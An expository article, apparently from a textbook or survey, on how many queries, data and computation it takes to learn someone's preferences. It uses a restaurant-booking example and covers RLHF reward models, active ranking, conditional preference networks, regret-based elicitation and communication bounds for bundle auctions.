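# How hard it is to learn what someone wants: queries, data and computation

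## What is being learned, and how its difficulty is measured

Preference learning is the study of how machines or people can find out what someone wants from that person's answers, choices or behaviour. Economists infer tastes from purchases, auction designers ask bidders what they would pay (they call this preference elicitation), and roboticists infer goals from demonstrations. Companies that build chatbots use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use human judgements to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output, and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly.

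Much of the theory concerns how many questions, how much data and how much computation it takes to learn what someone wants. Some wants take only a few questions to learn, others would take more than anyone could answer in a lifetime, and some facts about a person's wants can't be learned by watching them for any length of time. One small example will illustrate most of the definitions. Ruth lives in a town with 20 restaurants, and a software assistant books her dinners, starting with no information about her taste.

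### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is a person's ordering of options from worse to better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as subjective and comparative, so Ruth can prefer the bistro to the noodle bar without thinking either is good. Theorists usually assume that her preferences are complete (for any two options, she likes one at least as much as the other) and transitive (if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C). Real people break both conditions. One of the encyclopedia's examples has 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so every neighbouring pair is a tie, but someone who dislikes sugar clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

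A utility function u gives each option a number, so that x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023, *Recovering utility*). For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive, according to the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scoring Ruth's restaurants from 20 down to 1 works as well as using the squares of those scores, from 400 down to 1. Giving meaning to the gaps between the numbers requires further evidence, such as her choices between gambles.

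Ruth eats out more than once, and tonight's booking affects tomorrow's. The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (which evening it is, where she ate last, how much of her budget is left), actions (the possible bookings), probabilities of moving between states (a restaurant may turn out to be full) and a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The assistant aims for a policy with a high expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

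People find reward functions hard to write down. One reason, given in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012), is that people may confuse the reward of a step with the value of where it leads. For example, a cheap, dull dinner on Monday has a low reward even if it saves money for a splendid dinner on Friday.

### Where the evidence comes from

The assistant can learn what someone wants by asking questions, called queries. A comparison query asks "which of these two do you prefer?" A value query asks "how much is this bundle worth to you?", where a bundle is any set of goods, such as a starter and a dessert. A demand query asks "at these prices, which bundle would you buy?", which is the question a diner answers when ordering from a menu. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) studies value and demand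 queries in auctions where the worth of a bundle may not equal the sum of the worths of its parts, as with a pair of shoes, since either shoe is worth very little without the other.

It can also learn from observed choices, such as Ruth's old restaurant bills. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), each observation consists of the prices, the buyer's budget and the bundle the buyer chose. If Ruth used to make her own bookings, her calendar is a set of demonstrations, a record of states and the actions she took in them. Inferring a reward function from such a record is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of economists who watch workers choose between job offers and engineers who watch expert helicopter pilots. None of these records includes the reward itself. Kang also proves that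 the economists' dynamic model of such choices and a common IRL model are the same model when suitably scaled.

Ruth's action is informative only relative to what else she could have done. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) therefore treat every kind of evidence as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody wrote that set down. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person picks option c with probability proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very large β the person almost never errs.

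A behavioural model is an assumed link of this sort between what people want and what they do. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this one, applying it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and off-switches. If the model cannot describe how the person actually behaves (perhaps Ruth takes whichever restaurant the assistant mentions first), it is misspecified, and more data may only make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

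With two options and β = 1, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the bistro has reward 2 for Ruth and the noodle bar has reward 1. The difference is 1, so she picks the bistro with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. If the difference were 3, the probability would be about 0.95. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. How many comparisons it takes to estimate those differences well is a separate question.

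### Three goals

How much the assistant has to learn depends on how it will use the information. Blum and colleagues distinguish between exact learning, approximate learning and the search for one best allocation, and a similar distinction applies to learning what Ruth wants. We assume for now that she answers comparison queries without error and is never indifferent between two options.

The most demanding goal is to recover her preference exactly, which here means the full ranking. There are 20! possible rankings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A series of k yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rankings. Since log₂(20!) is about 61.1, the assistant needs at least 62 comparisons in the worst case. A sorting method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 62, so the bound is exact for 20 items. The same counting argument does not always give the exact minimum. For 16 items it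 gives 45, but *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) showed by exhaustive computer search that the true minimum is 46.

A weaker goal is to predict most of her future choices. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning formalizes this goal. The learner sees random observations and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of future cases from the same source.

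Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and somebody else now draws the pairs of restaurants at random. The assistant keeps any ranking that fits all of Ruth's answers. A ranking that is wrong on more than a tenth of the pairs fits all m answers with probability at most 0.9ᵐ, which is below e^(−0.1m). Summing this bound over all 20! rankings shows that 454 random pairs are enough to be 95% sure that no such ranking fits every answer.

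That is inefficient, since only 190 different pairs exist and 62 well-chosen questions would have produced the whole ranking. The number is high partly because the argument is crude and covers any distribution of pairs, but much of the excess comes from not choosing the questions. PAC learning is useful when there are too many options to rank, because the amount of data it needs depends on how varied the person's possible preferences are, and that variety can be modest even when the options are endless.

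Or Ruth may just want a good dinner tonight. Finding her favourite takes 19 comparisons. The assistant compares two restaurants, keeps the better one, compares it with the next, and so on through the list. No method can guarantee finding her favourite with fewer, because each of the other 19 must lose at least one comparison. If any of her top three would do, 17 comparisons are enough, since the assistant can ignore two restaurants and find the best of the other 18. It could also draw 10 restaurants at random and find the best of those with 9 comparisons. That restaurant would be in her top three about 89% of the time.

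The measure of success here is regret, the value lost by acting on what the assistant learned instead of on Ruth's true preference. Achieving low regret can be far easier than learning the full preference, and with bundles the difference can be enormous. Blum and colleagues describe a collector who will pay $100 for a complete set of n items and at most $50 for anything less, while a rival will pay at most $50 even for the complete set. The auctioneer can give everything to the collector without knowing what either would pay for any smaller bundle.

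Something similar holds for behaviour over time. Regan and Boutilier asked simulated users yes/no questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?" and chose each question to reduce the worst-case regret. Fewer than 50 questions led to near-optimal policies, which is less than one question per unknown reward value, but proving that a policy was near-optimal took more questions.

What the assistant learns this way may not apply to a new set of options. If Ruth's favourite closes, the 19 answers do not determine which restaurant comes second. Finding both takes up to 23 comparisons. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking people to compare hypothetical results of a whole transplant system, for instance trading deaths on the waiting list against survival after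 surgery. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of such results, and it needed about 40 questions per person. The allocation policy computed in the paper achieved 0.95 of the best value possible in hindsight, as measured by the resulting utility function, compared with 0.66 for the current US policy.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that preferences are a weighted sum. The same researchers prove that if one assumes only that more of each good thing is never worse, finding the best option for two people can take communication exponential in the number of objectives. Making a single good decision takes little communication when preferences have some structure or the options are few, but may take much more otherwise.

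### Four kinds of difficulty

**Query complexity** is the number of questions a learner must ask, in the worst case or on average. Researchers mostly report how it grows with the number of restaurants, n, and ignore constant factors. A count is O(g(n)) if, for large n, it stays below some constant times g(n). Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is O(n²). A count is Ω(g(n)) if, for large n, it stays above some positive constant times g(n). A full ranking takes Ω(n log n) questions, whatever the method. A count is Θ(g(n)) if both hold. Finding the favourite takes n − 1 comparisons, which is Θ(n).

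*On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds of this type for a person whose every answer is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. For a fixed level of confidence, finding the best of K items still takes Θ(K) comparisons and sorting them still takes Θ(K log K), so errors increase the number of comparisons by only a constant factor. This holds if the learner can choose each question based on earlier answers. A learner that must fix all its questions in advance needs at least on the order of K² comparisons to find the best item.

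Worst-case figures can overstate how many comparisons it takes to learn an ordinary person's ranking. Suppose the assistant starts from a published list of the 20 restaurants and inserts them one by one into Ruth's ranking, comparing each with those already ranked, from the bottom up. This takes 190 comparisons if her taste is the exact reverse of the list, about 111 on average if her taste is random, and 19 if she agrees with the list. The bound of 62 applies to the hardest case and has little bearing on someone whose taste the assistant can guess.

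**Data.** Sample complexity is the number of randomly drawn observations needed to reach a stated accuracy and confidence. It depends on how many patterns of choice the learner has to allow for, usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For a class of preferences, this is the largest number of pairs of options for which every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. With three restaurants A, B and C, all four patterns of answers to "A or B?" and "B or C?" fit some ranking. If "A or C?" is added, the pattern A over B, B over C and C over A fits no ranking, so the VC dimension is 2. For 20 restaurants it is 19 by the same reasoning.

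The difficulty of learning preferences need not depend on the number of options. For discounted preferences over outcomes spread across T periods, *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) puts the VC dimension between T − 1 and T + 1, even though there are infinitely many possible outcomes. The error bound that Chambers and colleagues prove for noisy choices depends on the VC dimension V and the number of observations n through √(V/n), so quadrupling V requires four times as much data to keep that term the same. If a buyer's utility can be any function that increases with the amount of goods, no finite number of observed purchases gives a useful guarantee for every source of data, according to earlier work described in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012).

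A learner can have all the information it needs and still lack the computing time to use it. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for solving every problem that has a fast method for checking solutions. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

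Blum and colleagues give an example in which there is nothing left to learn. Each of many bidders wants one particular bundle, and the auctioneer knows every bundle and every price. Picking the best set of winners whose bundles do not overlap is still NP-hard. With 40 bidders, trying every combination means checking about 10¹², and each further bidder doubles the number. NP-hardness again describes the worst case, and many particular auctions are easy.

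**Non-identifiability.** A learner's target is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Error-free answers to all 190 comparisons determine Ruth's ranking, but not how much more she likes her favourite than the runner-up. Mistakes would help, because under the Bradley–Terry model she contradicts herself more often on close pairs, so the frequency of her errors reveals the size of the gaps. Even then, the overall level of the rewards stays unknown, and so does their scale unless β is known, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. Behaviour over time leaves still more undetermined. For example, it can't reveal potential shaping, a kind of change to the reward function that leaves the best policies the same.

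Some of this ignorance is harmless, because adding 100 to the reward of every restaurant would not change any choice between them. The size of the gaps between rewards matters when the assistant has to take a risk for Ruth. For example, it might have to choose between a guaranteed table at her second choice and an even chance of one at her favourite, with the worst place in town if that fails. Her ranking alone does not determine which of these she would want.

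## Learning one person's ranking by asking for comparisons

Ruth's town has 20 restaurants, and the assistant can rank them all with 62 comparisons. Suppose she moves to a city with 1,000. Ranking n items takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, by the same counting argument that gives 62 for her town. This lower bound is about n log₂ n − 1.44n for large n, and for 1,000 restaurants it is 8,530 comparisons.

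A simple method comes close to the lower bound. The assistant inserts the restaurants into the ranking one at a time. It compares each new restaurant with the one in the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where the new one belongs, and so on. This takes at most 8,977 comparisons, or about 25 hours of Ruth's time at ten seconds per answer. If every ranking is equally likely, the lower bound also applies to the average number of comparisons, so choosing questions more cleverly can't bring the average below it. To ask far fewer questions, the assistant has to rule out most rankings in advance or settle for less than a full ranking.

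### Ideal points

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, rule out some rankings by assuming that preferences depend on distance. Each item is a point in d-dimensional space, and the learner knows where every item lies. The person has an ideal point in the same space, which the learner doesn't know, and prefers whichever of two items is nearer to it.

If restaurants differ in only one dimension, say spiciness, the assistant learns from Ruth's answer to "A or B?" which side of the midpoint between A and B her ideal lies on. Twenty restaurants have 190 midpoints, which cut the line into 191 intervals, and everyone whose ideal lies in the same interval has the same ranking. Binary search over the intervals finds Ruth's ranking in 8 questions instead of 62.

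In more dimensions, the points equally far from A and B form a line, a plane or, in general, a hyperplane. The hyperplanes for all the pairs cut the space into cells, with one ranking per cell. The number of cells, Q(n, d), follows from adding the items one at a time:

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) · Q(n − 1, d − 1), with Q(1, d) = Q(n, 0) = 1

For 20 restaurants in two dimensions this gives 17,006 rankings, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ without the assumption. For large n the count is close to n²ᵈ/(2ᵈ d!), so the lower bound on the number of questions grows like 2d log₂ n. With 1,000 restaurants and five dimensions, this expression is about 100, and including the constant factor lowers the bound to 88. The bound for an arbitrary ranking of 1,000 restaurants is 8,530 questions.

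Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the items in random order and inserts each into the ranking of the earlier ones. Before asking Ruth a question, it checks whether the answer already follows from her earlier answers, which confine her ideal point to some region. If the hyperplane between two restaurants doesn't cross that region, the whole region lies on one side and the assistant can infer the answer. Otherwise, it asks her. The check is a problem with linear constraints, which computers solve quickly.

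Most questions are unnecessary. After k items there are roughly k²ᵈ cells (ignoring constants), and the hyperplane between a new item and an old one crosses only about k²ᵈ⁻² of them. If all the possible rankings are equally likely, the chance that this hyperplane crosses the cell containing Ruth's ideal is on the order of d/k². The new item has k possible comparisons, so on average she needs to answer only about d/k of them. Adding this up over all n items gives at most a constant times d log n comparisons. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice as many comparisons as the lower bound.

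That is an average, and the worst case is much worse. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the items, such as points along a parabola, produce a cell with n − 1 sides. If Ruth's ideal lies in that cell, she has to answer the question for every side, because if she skipped one, the assistant could not tell her cell from the one across that side.

### Chosen questions and random ones

The same geometry makes random questions inefficient. To identify a cell exactly, the learner needs the answers for all its sides, and every cell has at least d of them. If the learner draws m of the N possible pairs at random, the chance of including d particular pairs is about (m/N)ᵈ. With 1,000 restaurants there are 499,500 pairs. In five dimensions, even a 50% chance of identifying the ranking takes about 435,000 random comparisons, and a 95% chance takes about 494,000. According to Jamieson and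 Nowak, fixing a list of questions in advance is no better, so the savings come from using the previous answers to choose each question.

However, this result is about recovering the ranking exactly, and Ruth would hardly notice if the assistant swapped her 611th and 612th choices. For 1,000 restaurants in five dimensions, about 640 random pairs are enough to give 95% confidence of being right on at least nine pairs in ten. This figure comes from the same counting argument that gave 454 pairs for an arbitrary ranking of 20 restaurants. Random questions therefore work reasonably well for learning her approximate ranking, although they are terrible for recovering the exact order.

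Adaptive questions also help when people make mistakes and the items have no known structure. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies how to find the top k of n items, where an item's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. Random comparisons take on the order of n log n/Δ² answers, where Δ is the difference in score between the kth-best item and the next. If the scores are evenly spaced, Δ is about 1/n and the total is about n³, ignoring logarithms. An adaptive learner needs only about n², because it can stop asking about items that are clearly in or out of the top k and ask more about those near the cutoff.

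Asking again only helps if the person's errors vary. If Ruth wrongly picks A over B every time, the assistant has to infer their order from other comparisons. In Jamieson and Nowak's method, it finds restaurants that may lie between A and B in her ranking, asks her to compare each of them with both, and takes a vote. They tried this on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were, taking each signal in turn as the ideal point. With the signals placed on a two-dimensional map, the algorithm requested 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of all pairs wrong. The map itself disagreed with 23% of the judgements, even though they had used all the data to draw it. So most of the error came from assuming that the signals fit on such a map, and more questions would not have removed it.

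### Which restaurants does she like at all?

Ruth may only want a list of restaurants she would enjoy. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, study a learner that can ask "do you like this one?" (a label query) and "which of these two do you like more?" They assume that her liking for a restaurant with features x is f(x) = w·x − b, where the weights w and threshold b are unknown, and that she likes it if f(x) ≥ 0. The restaurants she likes are then those on one side of a hyperplane (a half-space).

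Binary search finds the threshold in about log₂ n label queries when there is one feature, but with two features, label queries alone can require asking about every restaurant. If the restaurants lie on a circle when plotted by those features, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so learning that Ruth likes 999 of 1,000 restaurants does not reveal whether she likes the last one.

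Comparisons solve this problem in two dimensions. The assistant draws 30 restaurants at random, asks her to label them, and uses at most 30 comparisons to find q, the one she likes least among those she labelled as liked. Every other liked restaurant in the sample has a value of f at least as high as q's, so moving from q towards any of them cannot lower f. She must therefore like every restaurant in the cone that starts at q and spans the other liked ones. The same method works for the restaurants she dislikes. Each round has at least an even chance of labelling half of the remaining restaurants, so the expected number of questions is O(log n).

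With three or more features, the worst case again requires Ω(n) questions. Kane and colleagues arrange n items so that a question helps distinguish "likes nothing" from "likes only item i" only if it involves item i. Since each question involves at most two items, the learner has to ask about nearly all the items, which takes a number of questions proportional to n.

Either of two extra assumptions brings the number of questions back to about log n. If B bits are enough to describe each item, roughly B log n questions suffice. If instead every item lies at least a distance γ (the margin) from the boundary and within a distance ρ of the origin, roughly d log(ρ/γ) log n questions suffice. The first assumption is quite mild, since any real database stores its entries with limited precision. Under that assumption, about N² questions (ignoring constants and logarithms) can label all 2ᴺ combinations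 of N yes/no features, whereas label queries alone would take exponentially many. Kane and colleagues left open whether a learner could also do the computation efficiently. The obvious method checks every unlabelled combination after each round.

These results all rest on the inference dimension, the smallest k such that any k items include one whose label follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. It is 3 for a threshold on a line and 5 for half-planes. Suppose the assistant learns all the labels and comparisons for 4k random items, then draws one more. Fewer than k of these 4k + 1 items can have labels that don't follow from the rest, because any k of them include one whose label does. The new item is equally likely to be any of the 4k + 1, so the assistant can infer its label with probability above 3/4. Repeating this on the items whose labels are still unknown takes O(k log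 k · log n) questions in total. Conversely, if the inference dimension exceeds k, some set of k items requires on the order of k questions.

The argument works only if every answer is right, even when Ruth likes two places almost equally. Kane and colleagues suggest the Bradley–Terry model as one way to allow for mistakes in such cases, but they don't analyse it.

### If fish, then white wine

Some preferences depend on circumstances. Ruth wants white wine with fish and red with steak. A conditional preference network (CP-net) represents this with an arrow from the main course to the wine and a table of rules for each attribute. Each rule compares meals that are otherwise the same. A CP-net can leave some pairs of meals unordered, such as one with a better dessert and one at a better table.

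Filling in the tables is easy if the assistant knows which attributes depend on which, but usually it doesn't. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, consider two ways of finding out. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the person prefers one outcome to another. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete CP-net, and the person either accepts it or points out a pair of outcomes that it ranks wrongly. Acting on its current model and noticing when Ruth overrules it gives the assistant the same kind of information as an equivalence query.

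Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no efficient algorithm can learn CP-nets from corrections alone (equivalence queries), even if the arrows never form a loop. Suppose there are 1,000 attributes, and Ruth wants red wine only if ten particular ones all hold. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose those ten from the other 999. As the number of attributes grows, an unhelpful person can always find a correction that rules out only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

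Learning takes few queries if the assistant can also ask membership queries. Suppose Ruth preferred red wine on one evening and white on another, and the evenings differed in many attributes. The assistant takes the first evening, changes half of the differing attributes to match the second, and asks which wine she would prefer then. From her answer, it learns which half contains an attribute that affects her preference. By repeating this on that half, it finds one such attribute after at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ questions, where n is the number of attributes.

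A CP-net with r rules and e arrows therefore takes at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. In Koriche and Zanuttini's example, a robot learns that a woman's choice of shirt depends on whether her jacket and trousers match. That CP-net has six rules and two arrows, so nine proposals and six comparisons are enough when there are six items of clothing to consider. With 1,000 attributes instead of six, nine proposals and 20 comparisons would be enough. Each comparison is about as easy as such questions get, because the two outfits differ in only one item.

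A learner can also learn the whole ranking from comparisons alone, without corrections. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives a nearly optimal algorithm for this, but the number of questions is no longer logarithmic in the number of attributes. Comparing two outcomes that differ in one attribute tests whether the person cares about that attribute but not about any others, so the learner has to test every attribute, including the hundreds that turn out to be irrelevant.

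A learner may need far more queries if the person's preference on one attribute can depend on many others. Alanazi and colleagues show that the VC dimension of loop-free CP-nets over n yes/no attributes is 2ⁿ − 1 if an attribute may depend on any number of others, correcting an error in Koriche and Zanuttini's earlier bound. By a general theorem, the number of queries needed is at least 0.415 times the VC dimension, even if the learner can use both kinds of query. For 20 attributes, this is more than 435,000 queries. If each attribute depends on at most one other, Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm needs at most 196.

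### Stopping at a good decision

Often the assistant can stop long before it has a complete model, because the remaining uncertainty no longer matters much for the decision. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, make this precise. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit Ruth's answers so far. The maximum regret of an option x is the most she could lose by getting x instead of her true favourite:

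MR(x) = max over u in U and options y of [u(y) − u(x)]

The assistant recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret. This lowest value is the minimax regret, and once it falls below a chosen threshold, the questions stop. Suppose the assistant has narrowed down the utilities of three restaurants to these ranges:

| Restaurant | Lowest possible utility | Highest possible utility | Maximum regret |
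|---|---|---|---|
| Bistro | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Noodle bar | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| Grill | 10 | 70 | 80 |

It would recommend the bistro, with a maximum regret of 30, which occurs if the noodle bar is worth 90 and the bistro 60.

One rule for choosing the next question is to halve the widest range of possible utility values. The grill has the widest range, so the assistant asks whether it is worth at least 40. In practice, it can ask whether Ruth would prefer the grill to a gamble between the best and worst possible dinners. With n unknown utility values and a total uncertainty of m, this rule is guaranteed to bring the minimax regret below ε within about n log₂(m/ε) questions. But in this example the question doesn't help, because the minimax regret stays at 30 whatever Ruth answers.

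The current-solution rule instead asks about the options that produce the current regret, here the bistro and the noodle bar. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes it as picking the unknown value that could most reduce the regret between those two. Asking whether the noodle bar is worth at least 65 lowers the minimax regret to 15 if Ruth says yes and 10 if she says no. Asking her to compare the two restaurants directly is better, because it lowers the minimax regret to 10 whichever she prefers.

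This rule has no comparable guarantee, but Boutilier and colleagues found that it worked much better in practice than halving the largest gap. When Regan and Boutilier used it to learn reward functions, the minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, so the policy was provably optimal.

Minimax regret can be calculated quickly even when there are many options. One of Boutilier and colleagues' test problems had 47,775,744 possible houses. They assumed that a house's utility was a sum of terms that each involved at most three features, which left 160 unknown values. Their program picks a house, searches for the alternative and the utility function that make it look worst, and adds that pair to a list. It then uses the list to pick another house and repeats the search. It needed only seven pairs and took 0.48 seconds.

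A more thorough rule is to compute the minimax regret after each possible answer to each possible question, then pick the question whose worst answer leaves the lowest regret. This takes more computation. Planning several questions ahead is harder still. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) shows that choosing the best set of questions in advance is generally NP-hard when the options are discrete.

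The main alternative is Bayesian. The assistant starts with a probability for each utility function that Ruth might have, updates these probabilities after each answer, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. The expected value of information of a question q is the average improvement in that recommendation:

EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₓ E[u(x) | r] − maxₓ E[u(x)]

Here r runs over the possible answers. If no answer would change the booking, the question has no value, however much it teaches the assistant about Ruth. Some systems instead choose the question expected to reduce their uncertainty the most, which is often easier to compute. However, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) points out that often only a small part of the information matters for the recommendation.

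A recommender that shows Ruth several restaurants at once can show the ones she is most likely to enjoy and still learn as much as possible from her choice, if she always picks the one she likes best and the recommender looks only one question ahead. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) prove this in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*.

When the assistant asks Ruth which restaurant in a set she prefers, each possible answer leads it to book a particular restaurant. Offering her those bookings as a menu is at least as good for her, because she can choose among them herself. So the best menu is worth at least as much as the best question. But a menu can also be used as a question, and it is worth at least as much that way, because the assistant can book whatever she picks. The best menu is therefore also a best question of the same size.

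If the assistant thinks she probably wants fish but may want steak, the best pair of restaurants to show her may be a fish restaurant and a steakhouse, even if the two with the highest expected utilities are both fish restaurants.

The theorem holds for both minimax regret and expected utility, and similar results hold in the Bayesian case when Ruth sometimes picks the wrong option. Minimax regret has no natural way to handle such mistakes. If she says even once that she prefers the bistro when she really prefers the noodle bar, the assistant permanently discards her true utility function, and her actual regret may exceed the maximum it calculates. The Bayesian method can recover from a wrong answer, but it needs reasonable starting probabilities, and a recommendation that is good on average can still be bad for Ruth.

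## Preferences over bundles of goods: exponential in general, cheap with structure

So far Ruth has mostly been choosing one option at a time, but when she furnishes a flat, she chooses a bundle of items. A desk and a chair are complements, because each is worth more to her if she has the other. Two sofas are substitutes if she has room for only one. With n items there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty bundles, and her value for each could in principle be a separate fact about her. For 30 items, that is more than a billion facts.

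### Dividing items between two people

Suppose Ruth and her flatmate Omar are moving out and want to divide n items in the way that gives them the highest total value. They are honest and can exchange any messages. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, prove that every procedure guaranteed to find the best division also reveals a price for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty bundles. At these prices, Ruth and Omar each get the bundle they would choose to buy, and no other division would earn a seller more money. The prices may differ between Ruth and Omar, and the price of a bundle need not be the sum of the prices of its items.

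The proof starts from the complete record of one conversation. What Ruth and Omar each say depends only on their own values and the messages so far. So if several possible sets of values for Ruth and several for Omar fit the record, every pairing of them fits it too, and the chosen division must be the best one for every pairing. The proof then sets Ruth's price for each bundle, relative to the price of her own share, at the most she would gain by swapping her share for it under any of her possible values. It sets Omar's prices in the same way. At those prices, neither would want to swap under any of their possible values. If another division earned more money, Ruth and Omar would gain in total by switching to it under the values that give each of them the largest gain, so the chosen division would not be the best one for that pairing.

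In the worst case, these prices contain as much information as Ruth's full list of values. Whatever her values v are, every division is equally good if Omar values each bundle S at v(everything) − v(everything except S). For example, if Ruth would pay $30 for the desk, $40 for the chair and $100 for both, Omar would pay $60 for the desk, $70 for the chair and $100 for both, and all four divisions would be worth $100. But if the desk were worth $31 to Ruth and Omar's values stayed the same, the only best division would give her the desk and him the chair. The procedure therefore has to detect a one-dollar change in her value for any bundle.

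Suppose that two possible Ruths, with values v and v′, each talk to their own matching Omar and produce the same record, which ends with Ruth getting bundle T. The record also fits each Ruth paired with the other's Omar, so giving her T must be the best split in those cases too. For the first Ruth and the second Omar, that means v(T) − v′(T) ≥ v(S) − v′(S) for every bundle S. The other pairing gives the reverse inequality, so v(S) − v′(S) is the same for every S. It is zero for the empty bundle, so v and v′ are identical. Every possible list of values therefore needs its own record.

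Settling for an approximate answer helps less than one might expect. Ruth and Omar can each state one number, their value for the whole lot, and give everything to whoever states the higher one. This always achieves at least half of the best total. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing any more than half takes at least one bit for each bundle containing exactly half the items, or about 155 million bits for 30 items.

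In the argument, people value every bundle at 0 or 1. The best total is then at most 2, so a division worth more than half of the best total must itself be the best, and the earlier proof applies. Bundles of fewer than half the items can all be worth 0 and bundles of more than half can all be worth 1, which leaves one free bit for each bundle of exactly half. Nisan and Segal also prove that for some probability distributions over people's values, beating the simple method even on average takes exponential communication, though they don't claim that these distributions are realistic.

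People need to communicate much less when their values have some structure. If the items are identical, an exact solution takes about n numbers, but getting within any fixed percentage of the best total takes only on the order of log n bits. If the items are substitutes in a strong sense (raising the price of one never makes a buyer drop another), one price per item is enough, and a procedure can find suitable prices with polynomial communication.

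A slightly weaker assumption is that each item adds less value the more a person already has. Finding the best division is then exponential again, and so is guaranteeing more than 98.3% of the best total value when there are 30 items. Giving out the items one at a time, each to whoever gains most from it, guarantees at least half of the best total for any number of people.

### Forty shoes

One person's values can be hard to learn exactly even if they have a short description. In an example from Blum and colleagues, n shoes form n/2 pairs. Ruth will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a matching pair. She will also pay $1 for one special bundle that has one shoe from each pair, each chosen by a separate coin flip. For 40 shoes, a list of 21 bundles (the 20 pairs and the special one) describes her taste completely.

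Value queries reveal almost nothing about the special bundle. The assistant already knows that any bundle containing a pair is worth $1, and that any other bundle is worth $0 unless it is the special one. It therefore has to try the 2ⁿᐟ² candidates one by one, which takes an expected 2ⁿᐟ²⁻¹ queries, or 524,288 for 40 shoes.

Yet if two buyers of this kind share the shoes, an auctioneer can satisfy both by giving one pair to the first and the other 38 shoes to the second, and nobody needs to know either special bundle. Blum and colleagues show that a polynomial number of value queries is enough even if the auctioneer doesn't know which two-item bundles each buyer wants.

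Division is also easy when people want only small bundles. Suppose there are 1,000 items and two buyers, each with a list of desired bundles of at most three items. Each buyer values a larger set as much as the best listed bundle it contains. In the best division, each buyer gets one bundle from their list. If a coin flip decides who gets each item, the chance that both buyers get their full bundles is at least 1/64. The auctioneer can therefore draw 191 random divisions, ask both buyers what their shares are worth in each, and be 95% sure of finding the best division, regardless of the number of items.

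Blum and colleagues then construct a case in which the division itself is hard. They arrange n items in a square grid. One buyer wants any complete row and the other wants any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so they can't both be satisfied this way. Next, they flip a coin for each item. The first buyer would also accept all the heads, and the second would accept all the tails. The only way to satisfy both buyers is to give them these two sets.

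The auctioneer has to find this division without seeing the coins. It learns something new from a value query to the first buyer only if the bundle is missing at least one item from every row. The answer is yes only if all the missing items came up tails, which has probability at most 2^(−√n). The auctioneer therefore needs at least about half of 2^√n queries on average, which for a 20-by-20 grid is again about 524,000.

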